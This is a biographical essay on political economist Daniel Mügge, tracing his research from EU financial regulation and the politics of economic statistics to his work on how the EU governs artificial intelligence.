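# Daniel Mügge: from the politics of finance and economic statistics to AI governance

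## Education and research on financial regulation, to 2014

Daniel Mügge (born 1977) is a political economist, a scholar of how political power and economic activity shape each other. He holds the chair in political arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam, where he leads a research project on how the European Union governs artificial intelligence (AI). Before turning to AI, he spent years studying the regulation of financial markets and then the politics of economic statistics, and both subjects bear on AI governance. Like the officials now writing rules for AI, financial regulators deal with firms that often know the business better than they do, in markets where American companies are strong, and they cannot be sure what effects a rule will have. In the first part of his career, Mügge studied how European officials cope with these problems and who influences them.

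Mügge studied at the Otto-Suhr-Institut, the political science institute of the Freie Universität Berlin, and did his doctorate at the University of Amsterdam under the political economist Geoffrey Underhill. He defended his thesis, *Widen the market, narrow the competition*, on 23 September 2008, eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and received the degree with distinction. In 2009 the European Consortium for Political Research gave him its Jean Blondel Prize for the best political science dissertation in Europe, and the consortium's press published the book version in 2010.

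Mügge spent three months at the London School of Economics while working on his doctorate. The University of Amsterdam hired him as assistant professor in 2008 and promoted him to associate professor in 2013. He visited Harvard's Center for European Studies for the first half of 2012 and again for the academic year 2014/15. Until March 2016 he was lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, one of the main journals in his field.

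### The dissertation: what the banks wanted

Around 1990, European governments negotiated over a single market for securities (shares, bonds and the investment banking services around them) but achieved very little. Fifteen years later, the national markets were open, the rules were largely the same across countries, and governments had handed much of the rule-writing to European bodies. Why did governments accept in 2001 what they had refused a decade earlier?

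Mügge published the core of his answer two years before the defence, in *Reordering the market place* (2006), which rejected two standard explanations. The first, that mobile capital forced every country to liberalise, did not explain why countries liberalised at different times and in different ways, or why investment banks were posting record profits when fiercer competition should have hurt them. The second, that integration was a bargain between governments pursuing national interests, fitted the talks of 1990 quite well but those of 2000 badly, because by then the big banks no longer backed their governments.

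His own explanation begins with how few firms there were. In almost every rich country a handful, often fewer than ten, controlled wholesale finance, and they competed less on price than one might expect. The rules mattered more: who may trade where, how much capital a firm must hold in reserve, what it has to disclose. Large banks therefore had good reason to shape regulation, and also to care which body wrote it. Mügge's name for this was "competition politics", politics in which firms' worries about their rivals dominate. (Competition policy, the law against cartels and monopolies, is something else.)

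Any bank would like a closed market at home and open markets abroad. Within the EU it can rarely have both, because governments open their markets in exchange for the same elsewhere, so each bank has to decide which it values more. Mügge used this trade-off to explain banks' preferences between two legal techniques. Under mutual recognition, each country admits firms licensed by another member state but keeps many of its own rules, so a foreign bank must comply with two sets. Under harmonisation, everybody follows one set. A bank that fears new competitors at home will favour mutual recognition, while a bank that plans to expand abroad will favour harmonisation.

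Around 1990 even the biggest continental banks were fairly focused on their home markets, and many firms preferred protection. For example, London's SEAQ system, on which dealers traded by telephone, had drawn away almost a third of the trade in French shares, so France proposed concentrating trading on "regulated markets", which it defined to exclude telephone markets. Governments eventually adopted the principle, and by the mid-1990s SEAQ had dwindled. The main law to come out of the talks, the Investment Services Directive of 1993, relied on mutual recognition and left many loopholes. By 1996 some member states had put none of its provisions into national law.

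Mügge gave three reasons why the large banks then changed their minds. First, their cross-border business had grown in spite of the obstacles, which now cost them money. Second, large European companies, including the continental banks' oldest customers, had begun to raise funds by selling shares and bonds through Wall Street firms instead of borrowing from their usual bank; Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993. Third, from 1995 a single currency looked increasingly likely, and it would remove exchange-rate risk from much of the trade in securities. Most European banks that tried to compete with American banks in the United States lost heavily, so they set out to grow inside Europe instead, and for that they needed one set of rules. ABN AMRO and Deutsche Bank were at the centre of the lobbying for common rules, according to the publisher's description of the book at the bookseller Hive.

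The old conflict between countries gave way to one between large and small firms. In 2004, for instance, an association of big asset managers discussed merging with the federation of national fund associations, and asked that individual firms get 30 per cent of the votes. The Austrian, Belgian and Danish associations found this unacceptable because they feared losing influence. When the two bodies eventually agreed to merge, twelve of the largest managers immediately founded a new club that only firms could join.

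Common rules did not strictly require a new rule-making body, but as long as ministers negotiated, each defended local firms and the talks stalled. Specialists would agree more easily, and agreement favoured those who wanted open borders. Europe already had such specialists by then. Germany, France and the United Kingdom had each created or strengthened an independent securities regulator between 1995 and 1998, and Europe's regulators had formed an informal network in 1997. In 1999 the European Commission proposed a plan for more than forty new measures, and in 2001 governments adopted the Lamfalussy process, named after Alexandre Lamfalussy, who chaired the committee that designed it. Ministers and the European Parliament would pass framework laws, and expert committees would fill in the details. The regulators' network became the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR). The German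 government held out for a safety clause while the largest German banks were pressing for the plan.

The title of the thesis refers to this outcome, a wider market in which fewer firms could compete. National parliaments and ordinary citizens had little say. The 2006 article describes how, after the Enron and Parmalat scandals, European politicians asked CESR to study whether the EU should oversee credit rating agencies, the firms that grade the risk of debt. Before CESR reported back, its members had already agreed in the worldwide association of securities regulators that the agencies would face little scrutiny, which suited the leading banks. In the summer of 2007, after the article appeared, the agencies' abrupt downgrades of complex securities helped to set off the financial crisis.

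The argument explains timing well, unlike its rivals, but its evidence is harder for an outsider to check. Mügge drew on more than forty interviews for the article and more than fifty for the book, but he did not cite them individually in the article, partly for confidentiality. Much of the case also infers what banks wanted from where they did business, and this method cannot detect whether a bank misjudged its own interest.

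### European rules and American rules

By 2006 Mügge saw the main competition as transatlantic, between European and American banks. His edited volume *Europe and the governance of global finance* (Oxford University Press, 2014) covered the regulatory side of that relationship, in fields from banking, auditing and accounting to derivatives, money laundering and tax. It started from the premise of regulatory interdependence, meaning that one jurisdiction's rules change what another's can achieve. For example, a strict European rule may do little if the business it targets can move to New York.

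In his introduction, Mügge traced how global initiatives had spurred the EU to integrate its own financial rules since the 1980s, and how this integration then made the EU a regulatory power in its own right. States bargain over financial rules mainly with access to their home markets, and a single market of more than two dozen countries gives more leverage than the market of any one of them.

The contributors found that Europe and the United States mostly adapted to each other and were willing to accept each other's peculiarities, although the crisis might have been expected to set them against each other. It is less clear how equal the two had become. Oxford University Press's summary of the book presented the EU as a rival to the United States in shaping global rules, while Mügge's more cautious introduction held that the EU had not challenged American dominance even after the crisis.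 He presented the volume in July 2014 at Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, alongside a European Commission official.

### From interests to uncertainty

The crisis also left Mügge with a question closer to his dissertation, which was why governments had made only modest changes to financial regulation when many people had expected an overhaul. The usual explanation was that the banks had lobbied against sweeping reform. Mügge's earlier work had prepared him to give the same explanation, and at first he did. In a 2018 interview with E-International Relations, he described his pieces from 2009 and 2010 as "very mechanistic", with the Germans wanting one thing, the French wanting another, and both going to Brussels to fight it out.

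Political scientists call this way of thinking materialist. It holds that interests follow from economic position, so a large international bank wants open borders because it gains from them, and politics is a contest among actors who know what they want. Constructivists hold that people first have to work out what their interests are, using shared beliefs about how the economy works, which may be wrong and may change. Both can accept that banks lobby, but they disagree about whether the banks' aims themselves need explaining.

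Mügge's approach changed gradually, and a working paper from the year of his first Harvard stay shows it partway through the change. In *Financial regulation in the European Union*, Mügge (2012) criticised earlier research, including his own 2010 book, for treating the preferences of banks and governments as self-evident. Before the crisis, officials, bankers and many scholars had shared a belief in open and integrated markets. He asked how far habit and how far material interests had sustained that belief, and he declined to choose between ideas and interests as explanations.

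Research on accounting standards with his colleague and doctoral student Bart Stellinga pushed him further. These standards determine what a bank's assets are worth on paper, and so whether the bank looks solvent. Suppose a bank bought a bond for 100 euros and its market price has dropped to 70. Under fair value accounting, the bank records a loss of 30 at once. Under historical cost accounting, roughly speaking, the bond stays on the books at 100. Fair value accounting turns rising prices into profits in a boom, which encourages banks to take more risk. In a panic, it turns falling prices into losses, which reduce banks' capital and force them to sell, so that prices fall further. Historical cost accounting dampens these swings but lets problems build up unseen. It also works badly for derivatives, contracts that may cost little at the start and a great deal at the end.

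In *The unstable core of global finance* (2015), Mügge and Stellinga traced the European debate over these two methods. Cristie Ford, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, presented its argument as a test of whether expertise or lobbying decided policy in three rounds between 1997 and 2013. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the private body that writes the standards, wanted fair value. Banks wanted the freedom to use fair value in good times and historical cost in bad ones. The IASB would have won if expertise had decided the matter, and the banks would have won if lobbying had, but neither did, and regulators kept wavering.

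Stellinga and Mügge returned to the case in *The regulator's conundrum* (2017). In 2005 the EU struck out parts of the IASB's standard to shield firms from market swings, but it also struck out clauses that banks wanted to keep for the discretion they allowed. In October 2008, under threat of a second deletion, the IASB let banks stop valuing many assets at market prices, and tens of billions of euros in losses went unrecorded that year. In 2009 banking regulators asked for some freedom to switch methods when markets break down, but insisted in the same document that any switch be rare and irrevocable.

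The two authors argue that regulators wavered because no stable answer existed. Valuations affect the prices they are meant to measure, because people buy and sell based on them. Economists and sociologists call this reflexivity. It also makes a strict public rule dangerous, because a regulator who prescribes one valuation method for all banks may lead them all to make the same mistake at the same time.

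The most striking evidence in the 2017 article concerns credit ratings. In 2011 the European Commission proposed requiring rating agencies to get confirmation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), CESR's successor, before changing their methods. ESMA led the opposition, because investors might think the ratings were officially approved. This suggests that the industry was not the only obstacle to tougher rules. Stellinga and Mügge acknowledged that ESMA was also partly protecting itself, since an authority that approves a method shares the blame when it fails.

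Their case on bank liquidity is weaker. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where banking regulators from many countries meet, proposed that banks hold enough easily sold assets to survive thirty days of stress. Banks protested, and in 2013 the committee loosened the rule and delayed full application to 2019. Regulators had worried from the start that a narrow list of safe assets would set off a scramble for those assets. Because their objections overlapped with the banks', it is impossible to tell from the outcome alone how much influence each group had, and regulators' sincere doubts may have originated in the banks' arguments.

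Mügge still accepts lobbying as an explanation. In 2018 he took it for granted that banks generally dislike restrictive rules and fight for their interests. His earlier and later work are also more consistent than his talk of a shift suggests. The dissertation was mostly about market access, where firms can tell fairly well which rules will help them. Paris brokers, for example, knew what SEAQ was costing them. Lobbying explains a good deal in such disputes, but much less in those over financial stability, the subject of the accounting research, where nobody could tell what effects a rule would have. Banks can also benefit without lobbying, because regulators have a public reason to relax a strict rule if it threatens to bring down large banks during a crisis. Stellinga and Mügge called this dependence on banks "highly undesirable" and argued for an economy that relies less on credit.

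## The chair in political arithmetic and the FickleFormulas project, 2014 to 2021

The accounting research had made Mügge wary of explaining rules simply by the interests they serve, and it had shown him how much can depend on a method of calculation. He next studied how governments measure whole economies. In 2014 he won two grants for this work: a Vidi grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) for *The Politics of Economic Measurements*, and a Starting Grant of just under €1.5 million from the European Research Council (ERC) for *The Global Politics of Macroeconomic Measurement*. Together they funded most of the FickleFormulas project. Mügge uses "formula" to mean the whole procedure for calculating a macroeconomic indicator, a figure that summarises an entire economy, such as GDP or the inflation rate.

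The University of Amsterdam appointed Mügge professor of political arithmetic from 1 September 2016, and he gave his inaugural lecture on 16 June 2017. According to the university's *Daniel Mügge professor of Political Arithmetic* (2016), the chair's task was to study indicators as instruments of government and the political decisions behind them. Sources differ on the dates of the FickleFormulas project. Its ERC grant was due to run from September 2015 to August 2020, but the last reporting period ended in June 2021.

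### An old name for evidence-based policy

The Englishman William Petty invented "Political Arithmetick" in the 17th century. In the 1650s England's rulers put him in charge of the Down Survey, a census and mapping of Ireland meant to tighten their hold on the colony. Petty reasoned that this required knowing who lived there and what land there was. He later developed this into a general doctrine that rulers should rely on counting and measuring instead of superstition, religious fervour or gut feeling.

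In an essay on his University of Amsterdam page, Mügge stresses that Petty was open about counting people and land in order to change a society, and never claimed to do it for knowledge alone. A century later, Adam Smith distrusted political arithmetic. He thought the data were patchier than neat tables suggested, and that their apparent objectivity could hide political motives.

Although the term "political arithmetic" died out, the practice spread, usually because governments faced a problem. In the 19th century, alarmed by the growing numbers of urban poor, they began to count workers and later to track their living costs. The economist Simon Kuznets produced a measure of American national income in 1934, during the Depression, and GDP grew out of such work and the needs of wartime planning. By the 1950s these indicators were a normal part of economic policy.

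Officials today do much as Petty did, except that they expect figures to take the politics out of a decision. Mügge thinks this is impossible, because nobody can measure unemployment or inflation without first deciding what to count. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a person without a job is idle by choice, or how much of a new telephone's higher price is inflation and how much reflects a better telephone. Such decisions help some people and hurt others, so he calls evidence-based policy "political arithmetic in self-denial". He assumes, however, that many of the biases are unconscious, and he thinks it naive to hope that governments could do without statistics.

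Mügge thinks citizens share the blame because they make two incompatible demands. For example, parents complain that a child's marks depend on the teacher's sympathies, but when the school brings in an objective test, the same parents complain that it doesn't do justice to their child.

Mügge's inaugural lecture, *The Political Underbelly of Economic Measurements* (2017), called for a "Numeracy 2.0". His later remarks suggest that, beyond being able to work with figures, he wanted people to understand the choices that go into a figure and what they therefore cannot learn from it. Summing up the project for the University of Amsterdam in 2021, he said that people have to get "number-smarter". He also wanted governments to pursue some goals without solid figures to back them, so that good ideas do not fail merely because a cost-benefit analysis cannot capture them.

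### What the team set out to find

Criticism of GDP was nothing new by 2015. Much less was known about why countries use one formula and not another. The original plan, in CORDIS's *Fickle Formulas. The Political Economy of Macroeconomic Measurement* (CORDIS is the EU's database of research projects), named growth, unemployment, inflation and public deficits as the measurements that inform policy. It had five sub-projects:

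- a comparison of how four indicators had evolved in the United Kingdom, the United States, France and Germany;
- a study of how the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had harmonised statistics across countries;
- a database of "measures of measures", for testing explanations quantitatively;
- two sub-projects on the politics of measurement in China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

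The project had six sub-projects, according to the final report on CORDIS. They no longer covered India but now included a study of inflation measures in the Dutch Caribbean. Mügge himself did the comparison of rich countries, which examined questions such as why some include property prices in inflation and others do not, and why some count a person as employed after one hour of paid work a week while others require twelve.

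The team at first strongly suspected that governments adjusted the formulas in their own favour, without quite faking the numbers. They expected a government worried about joblessness to define unemployment narrowly, and one with a grievance about trade to choose the method that made its deficit look large. In 2018 Mügge told E-International Relations that they had found "very little evidence of that". The trade figures best illustrate why he changed his mind.

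### One flow of goods, two figures

Every shipment from Mexico to the United States should appear in trade statistics twice, once as a Mexican export and once as an American import. The two values differ slightly because import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures do not. These costs rarely exceed ten per cent of a good's value, so a much larger gap points to a measurement problem.

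Lukas Linsi, a postdoctoral researcher in the team, and Mügge made this comparison on a large scale. *Globalization and the Growing Defects of International Economic Statistics* (Linsi and Mügge 2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, draws on IMF records going back to 1945. They found 294,546 cases in which two countries had separately reported the same yearly flow of goods. The gaps between the two figures were often far too large for freight and insurance to explain, and they had not shrunk over the decades, although the IMF had worked all that time to align countries' methods.

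Users of these data seem largely unaware of the problem. Linsi and Mügge also wrote to 441 economists who had published on international economics, and 71 completed their survey. Most put the error in such figures at around five per cent, and close to 90 per cent agreed that the quality of the data had improved over twenty years. With so few replies, the survey gives only a rough impression, which is all Linsi and Mügge intended.

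Their figures for the American trade deficit in goods in 2014, in billions of dollars, show how much depends on whose records one reads:

| Trading partner | Deficit in US records | Deficit in partner's records |
|---|---|---|
| China | 343 | 243 |
| Mexico | 54 | 103 |
| Canada | 36 | 88 |
| Germany | 74 | 79 |
| France | 15 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 7 |

The American figures for the US trade deficit are larger than the partner countries' figures for China and France, but smaller for the other four countries. For Mexico, a favourite target of American complaints about unfair trade, the Mexican figure is almost twice the American one. If Washington had been bending its statistics to support such complaints, the American figures should be the larger ones.

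The gap with China was about $100 billion in 2014, and Mügge put it at roughly $120 billion a year in the 2018 interview. Part of it arises because American customs officers record Chinese goods that pass through Hong Kong as coming from China, while their Chinese colleagues may have recorded an export to Hong Kong. Mügge pointed to another cause, on the American side. An iPhone shipped from China may contain a screen from Japan or Taiwan, but the American figures count its whole value as an import from China, whereas from the Chinese point of view China only assembled the parts. Part of the American deficit with China is therefore a deficit with the places that made the parts.

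The gap has since changed direction. In *Is the US-China trade war spoiling international trade statistics?*, Stan, Linsi and Mügge counted Hong Kong together with China and corrected for freight and insurance. On that basis, the Chinese side has reported the larger imbalance since 2019. If the motives were political, the opposite would be expected, because Beijing would play the imbalance down and Washington would exaggerate it. A more likely cause is that American importers understate their purchases to avoid the new tariffs. The paper found possible under-reporting in 43.4 per cent of the product types under extra tariffs and in 36.5 per cent of the others. The difference is modest, and Stan, Linsi and Mügge say that tariffs cannot be the full explanation. Still, it suggests that people do falsify trade data, and that many of them do so on customs forms for the companies they work for.

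The comparison can show that errors in trade data do not follow governments' political interests. It cannot test GDP, unemployment or public debt figures, because no second country keeps a matching record. In *Many shades of wrong* (2022), two members of the team, Roberto Aragão and Linsi, accepted that governments do manipulate economic statistics and studied how they do it. The finding is therefore best read as a claim that political tampering happens but accounts for little of the error in the trade figures.

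### Why statisticians keep standards they know to be outdated

Even an accurate figure may measure the wrong thing. When a European company buys an American one and pays with its own shares, the American shareholders end up owning foreign shares. The statistics record this as an investment abroad, although no money has left the country. Linsi and Mügge cite a US Treasury analysis in which such swaps made up nearly two-thirds of the recorded American "outflows" into foreign shares in the 1990s. They call the difference between what a figure is supposed to represent and what it records the concept-measurement gap. It has grown because the basic categories of these statistics date from the middle of the 20th century, when most production was of physical goods and took place inside one country.

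Statisticians know about these problems, and one described recent repairs to the system as "plasters on the holes of a sinking ship". In *The national accounting paradox*, Mügge and Linsi (2020) drew on interviews with two dozen leading statisticians and on the IMF's archives to explain why the profession neither overhauls the standards nor admits publicly how uncertain the figures are. They concluded that the obstacle was the profession's idea of good data, which consists of four norms: comparability between countries, continuity over time, certitude (relying as little as possible on judgement) and coherence (fitting each figure with all the others). Each norm is sensible on its own, but together they make outdated standards very hard to change.

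The treatment of foreign investment shows how certitude works. Economists want to distinguish a company that builds up a lasting business abroad from an investor who buys foreign shares for a quick profit. Early editions of the IMF's manual left this to the judgement of national statisticians. Later the IMF switched to a fixed rule, under which a stake of ten per cent or more counts as direct investment and anything smaller as portfolio investment. Everyone who applies the rule gets the same result, but it may be wrong, since hedge funds now buy large stakes and sell them soon after. Also for the sake of consistency, statisticians assign a company to the country where it is legally resident. Amazon's European business therefore counts as a Luxembourg company, although its owners are mostly American.

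The need to keep statistics comparable over time was already an obstacle to reform in 1967, when the IMF was worried about investments routed through "empty shell" companies. The British statistical office agreed that the figures should ideally show where money originally came from and where it ended up. But it opposed a partial reform because the resulting break in the series might do more harm than good.

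The need for comparability slows reform because a new measure is of little use until many countries adopt it. Since 2008 the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, has asked governments to report separately on new factories, takeovers and money that only passes through shell companies. Few do, so the better figures cannot go into international databases. The need for coherence makes even small corrections laborious because the accounts are linked. A trade deficit in one table must match a capital inflow in another, so anyone who redefines one has to adjust the other.

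The same norms discourage statisticians from publishing their doubts. The US Census Bureau put the 2017 trade deficit with Mexico at $70.952 billion. Mügge and Linsi suggest that a range of $65 billion to $75 billion might have been more honest. Even that range is far too narrow by their own earlier evidence, which showed that the Mexican figure for 2014 exceeded the American one by about $49 billion.

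This explanation resembles Mügge's account of bank regulators, who also had good professional reasons for their unsatisfactory decisions, and it has a similar weakness. In its final report to the ERC, the team rejects the ideas that powerful defenders of the status quo or ignorant statisticians were to blame. But much of the evidence comes from statisticians, who are unlikely to describe themselves as self-interested. Mügge and Linsi quote a former deputy director of the Dutch statistical office, who wrote that such institutions have to guard the authority of their statistics and are therefore reluctant to dwell on the shortcomings. Statistical offices have an interest in guarding that authority, even if doing so is also a professional norm. Material interests also appear elsewhere in the project's findings. Some smaller countries in the Global South adopted international standards because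 international organisations offered them incentives, and often applied the standards only superficially.

### South Africa's discouraged work seekers

China and South Africa had other reasons for accepting international standards. The doctoral researcher Joan van Heijster studied the adoption of GDP in China, where it was an important symbol of the turn to a market economy in the 1980s. The South African case is more surprising, because the country's statisticians gave up a definition of unemployment that suited the country better than the international one.

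The International Labour Organization (ILO) counts people as unemployed only if they have no paid work, are available for work and are actively looking for it. This definition dates from the 1920s and has its origins in factory work in Europe and North America. It fits South Africa badly because apartheid forced many black South Africans to live hundreds of miles from industrial jobs, and people who know there is no work nearby often stop looking. Many rural women who grow their own food would prefer a salary but cannot afford a long job search. Statisticians call people who want a job but have given up looking "discouraged work seekers", and the ILO definition does not count them as unemployed.

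Suppose that of 100 people, 60 work, 20 are looking for work and 20 have given up looking. Under the narrow definition, those who have given up are not in the labour force, so the unemployment rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. If they count as unemployed, it is 40 out of 100, or 40 per cent. If ten of the job seekers also give up, the narrow rate falls to 10 out of 70, about 14 per cent, even though nobody has found work. The broad rate stays at 40 per cent.

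After apartheid ended, South African statisticians used a broad definition of unemployment that included the discouraged. In *The Lure of Ill-Fitting Unemployment Statistics* (2020), Mügge and his colleague Juliette Alenda-Demoutiez asked why the country later adopted the ILO standard. They found that nobody had forced it to. The statisticians chose the standard to protect themselves against accusations of bias. Whether someone is "discouraged" depends partly on that person's own account, so the statistics agency could be accused of inflating unemployment. When it narrowed the definition, the opposition accused it of understating unemployment instead. It could defend an international standard against both charges. In a piece for The Conversation, *Data fails to capture complexity of South Africa's unemployment crisis*, the two wrote that the agency had little choice if it wanted to remain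 credible.

In this case, political pressure shaped the formula through the statisticians' fear of looking political, the reverse of what the team had originally suspected. The case also suggests that a country may stick most firmly to an international standard where the standard fits worst, because any home-made alternative would be controversial there.

The article's subtitle, about discouraged workers disappearing from the unemployment rate, is true only of the headline rate. Until mid-2025 the national agency, Stats SA, also published an expanded rate that included them, and it has since replaced that rate with a slightly broader measure. For the third quarter of 2025, Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* gives an official rate of 31.9 per cent and a broader one of 42.4 per cent. The broader measure adds 9 percentage points to the rate for men and 11.8 for women, which supports the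 two authors' claim that the narrow definition hides more of women's unemployment than men's.

### Distrust of statistics

Mügge knew that work of this kind can encourage people who want to dismiss every inconvenient number. In a December 2020 talk, reported in Utrecht University's *Don't let the numbers do the talking* (2020), he recalled that looking behind the figures had been "sort of rebellious" when he started six years earlier, but said that doubting them had since become mainstream.

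Mügge replies that exaggerated trust in statistics causes much of the distrust. People hear that a figure is rock-solid, discover that it rests on debatable choices and conclude that statisticians make everything up. He argued in the 2018 interview that claiming less for statistics in the first place can prevent some of this backlash. In *Economic statistics as political artefacts*, published online in 2020, he rejected the choice between praising economic data and vilifying them. He wrote that quantification is indispensable for public policy and neither good nor bad in itself.

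He and Linsi had already tried to hold this position in a public dispute. In early 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was considering a new way of counting trade. Goods passing through the United States would count as imports when they arrived but no longer as exports when they left, which would make the trade deficit look bigger. In an article for the *Washington Post*, now on the politics site Good Authority, Linsi and Mügge condemned the idea as a distortion of official statistics. They also told the White House's critics that the existing figures were much less accurate than those critics seemed to believe, and that anyone who presented such statistics as "the economic truth" would lose the argument in the end.

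Candour may not protect trust, and some of the project's own evidence suggests that it does not. In one year, Irish GDP jumped by 23 per cent because companies had moved activities there on paper. Two senior statisticians whom Mügge and Linsi quote worried that people would use such oddities to discredit statistics in general. South Africa's statistical agency got into trouble when it published softer but more realistic numbers. Mügge and Alenda-Demoutiez nevertheless urged its statisticians to be bold again, and told politicians that they had a duty to respect the effort. If the politicians ignore that duty, the statisticians will be as exposed as before.

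## The move to AI regulation, 2018 to 2023

In December 2018, midway through the statistics project, E-International Relations asked Mügge where he saw the most exciting debates in his field. He said he was most intrigued by how digital technology would change the relations between capital and labour and the global distribution of well-paid and badly paid work. He added that he had never studied this and that few other people seemed to be doing so. He also advised young scholars to spend some of their time, though not their whole career, on an exciting topic that nobody else is watching.

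He spent the academic year 2020/21 back at the Otto-Suhr-Institut in Berlin as a Humboldt fellow. The Humboldt Foundation's entry gives 1 August 2020 as the start and the political scientist Thomas Rixen as his host. It lists artificial intelligence, economic statistics and political economy as keywords, so he was already combining these subjects, unless the foundation updated the keywords later. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that bans some uses of AI and places duties on others according to their risk. By November Mügge was publishing on the subject, and in March 2022 the Dutch Research Council awarded him a Vici grant of €1.5 million.

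The grant funded a research group and a five-year project, RegulAite, due to start in September 2022. According to the University of Amsterdam's announcement, the project would examine how much the effectiveness of EU rules depends on the United States, China and global standard-setting bodies. It would also compare approaches to "AI diplomacy", meaning the EU's dealings on AI with other countries and in international bodies. The team planned to map the EU's dependence first, then develop future scenarios and set out the advantages and drawbacks of each choice.

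In a May 2022 interview with the University of Amsterdam (2022), Mügge explained why AI needs rules, citing privacy, discrimination and military uses, and why Europe cannot write them in isolation. He did not say what had drawn him away from statistics, so any explanation is a guess. Timing may have played a part, since FickleFormulas was ending just as the EU became the first major jurisdiction to publish draft rules for AI. The new subject may also have appealed to him because it took him back to European rules for an international industry, where the lobbying was familiar. He told the university that big technology companies were fighting restrictive rules while Brussels badly needed their knowledge to write rules that worked.

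### Regulatory interdependence

In January 2022, Mügge set out the problem in *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation. He took the premise of regulatory interdependence from his 2014 volume on finance and distinguished three forms of it.

Coordination problems are the mildest. Two governments may want the same thing but write incompatible rules, so firms cannot easily sell in one market what they made for the other.

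Competition begins when one government wants stricter rules than the rest. Its firms bear costs that foreign rivals avoid, and foreign firms must adapt their products or stay out of its market. Some governments impose such rules out of real concern and others to protect local firms.

An indirect spillover occurs when lax rules abroad damage something people at home care about, as when weak logging rules speed up the destruction of rainforest. Mügge noted that economists writing about interdependence rarely consider such spillovers. He thought they were important for AI because many democratic governments fear that authoritarian regimes will develop tools of oppression that spread and keep other autocrats in power.

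How tightly all this binds a government depends on how strict it wants to be, how large its market is and how advanced its own technology is. The essay lists eight possible responses:

| Response | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Benign neglect | Doing nothing, which makes sense if foreign rules cost little and do not undermine one's own |
| Regulatory competition | Loosening the rules to help domestic firms |
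| Regulatory concessions | Giving up a goal because the foreign product has no substitute and the government has no leverage |
| Regulatory protectionism | Keeping out products that break the rules, at the price of less choice at home |
| Exporting domestic rules | Making foreign firms comply in return for market access; this needs an attractive market and rules that are easy to check |
| International standards | Agreeing on rules with enough other governments to set the terms for the market |
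| Private standards | Adopting rules that industry bodies write; a second-best option, with a risk that companies capture the process |
| Mutual recognition | Accepting another country's different rules because they are about equally strict |

Several of these tools come from the study of finance. Mügge points out that the EU and the United States have used mutual recognition with each other in finance, as EU members did among themselves. He uses accounting, which he researched with Stellinga, as his example of a government's reluctance to leave standards entirely to private bodies.

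In *Cooperation á la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation*, a November 2021 post on a London School of Economics blog, Mügge wrote that picking and choosing among such tools had served the EU well in finance. His earlier work on mutual recognition and on how regulators' expert bodies handled credit rating agencies is less positive. In the post, he nevertheless recommends small expert forums for technical standards that need frequent updating. He warns that companies may capture private standard-setting but offers no remedy.

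### Choosing an approach for each application

Much of the debate in 2021 was about whether the EU should defend its own approach to AI or join global or transatlantic rules. Mügge thought the EU did not have to make one choice for all of AI, because the technology has so many uses. For instance, if the EU and the United States agreed on safeguards for software that scores university applications but not for software that scores loan applications, they could share a standard for universities and keep separate rules for loans.

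To sort such cases, he asked of each regulatory concern how much cooperation the EU needs to achieve its aim, and how much the economy loses if European rules are stricter than everyone else's. If either the need or the loss is large, the EU has reason to seek a shared standard. If both are small, it can go its own way.

Self-driving cars are the easy case. They drive on European roads, so European authorities can set and test safety standards whatever other countries do. Manufacturers can also adapt cars to local rules fairly cheaply.

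Strict rules on consent for the use of medical data score high on both questions. If European developers have to get consent from every patient whose scans they use and foreign developers don't, the foreign system will be cheaper to build, and its makers can sell it worldwide. European authorities will also struggle to check how a foreign company obtained its data, because the finished product doesn't show it. In the May 2022 interview, Mügge imagined a promising Chinese system that detects cancer early. He said that before a hospital uses it, one would want to know whether its data was obtained ethically.

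The two questions can also have different answers. A government can easily forbid its own banks to use AI for trading shares, but the banks may then lose business around the world. For automated weapons, the need for cooperation decides whether a government can regulate them alone, whatever the economic cost. In the blog post, Mügge called the EU "entirely dependent" on other major powers if it wants to stop such weapons from spreading.

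The weapons case also shows a gap in the framework, which identifies where the EU needs a shared standard but not whether it can get one. When global agreement is not possible, Mügge's fallback is agreement among a smaller group of like-minded countries. That may work for trade in software, but it does little about weapons that countries outside the group are building.

Another difficulty has grown since the essay appeared, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. It was then still natural to think of AI as separate products for separate purposes, but one large language model can now assess a loan application, summarise a medical file and write propaganda. Governments can still regulate each of these uses differently, but a rule about how a company trains the model affects them all. Mügge did distinguish between rules for developing AI and rules for using it, and his approach now fits rules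 for use much better than rules for development.

### Can the EU export its rules?

Many supporters of the AI Act had a simpler strategy. They expected the Act to define the global standard, as *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes. The "Brussels effect" is the idea that foreign companies accept EU rules because they cannot afford to lose the EU market. They then often follow the same rules elsewhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. If this worked for AI in general, the EU would have little need to choose a strategy for each application.

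Mügge accepts that the EU has often exported its rules in this way, deliberately and by accident, and he praised its decision to go ahead alone with the General Data Protection Regulation. But exporting rules is only one of his eight responses, and it depends on conditions that AI often fails to meet. Compliance is hard to check if a rule concerns training data. A threat to shut out a foreign product is hard to believe if European firms offer no replacement. And companies that can cheaply make a European version have no reason to change what they sell elsewhere, so self-driving cars are a poor candidate for exporting rules, even though the EU can easily regulate them alone.

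Europe's weakness in technology gives its regulators one advantage. In the University of Amsterdam's *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), Mügge remarked that it is easier to be tough on companies from elsewhere. But those companies' home governments may defend them. *Reining in the US 'tech-industrial complex'* (2025), from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), describes how the Trump administration used repeated tariff threats to undermine foreign rules on online content and competition, above all the EU's. Market access thus gives the United States leverage over the EU as well.

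Csernatoni (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also warns that the EU's recent turn to deregulation endangers its credibility as a setter of norms. These developments support Mügge's doubts about relying on market size. They are also a problem for his alternative, since a US government that objects to strict European rules in general is unlikely to bargain over them one application at a time.

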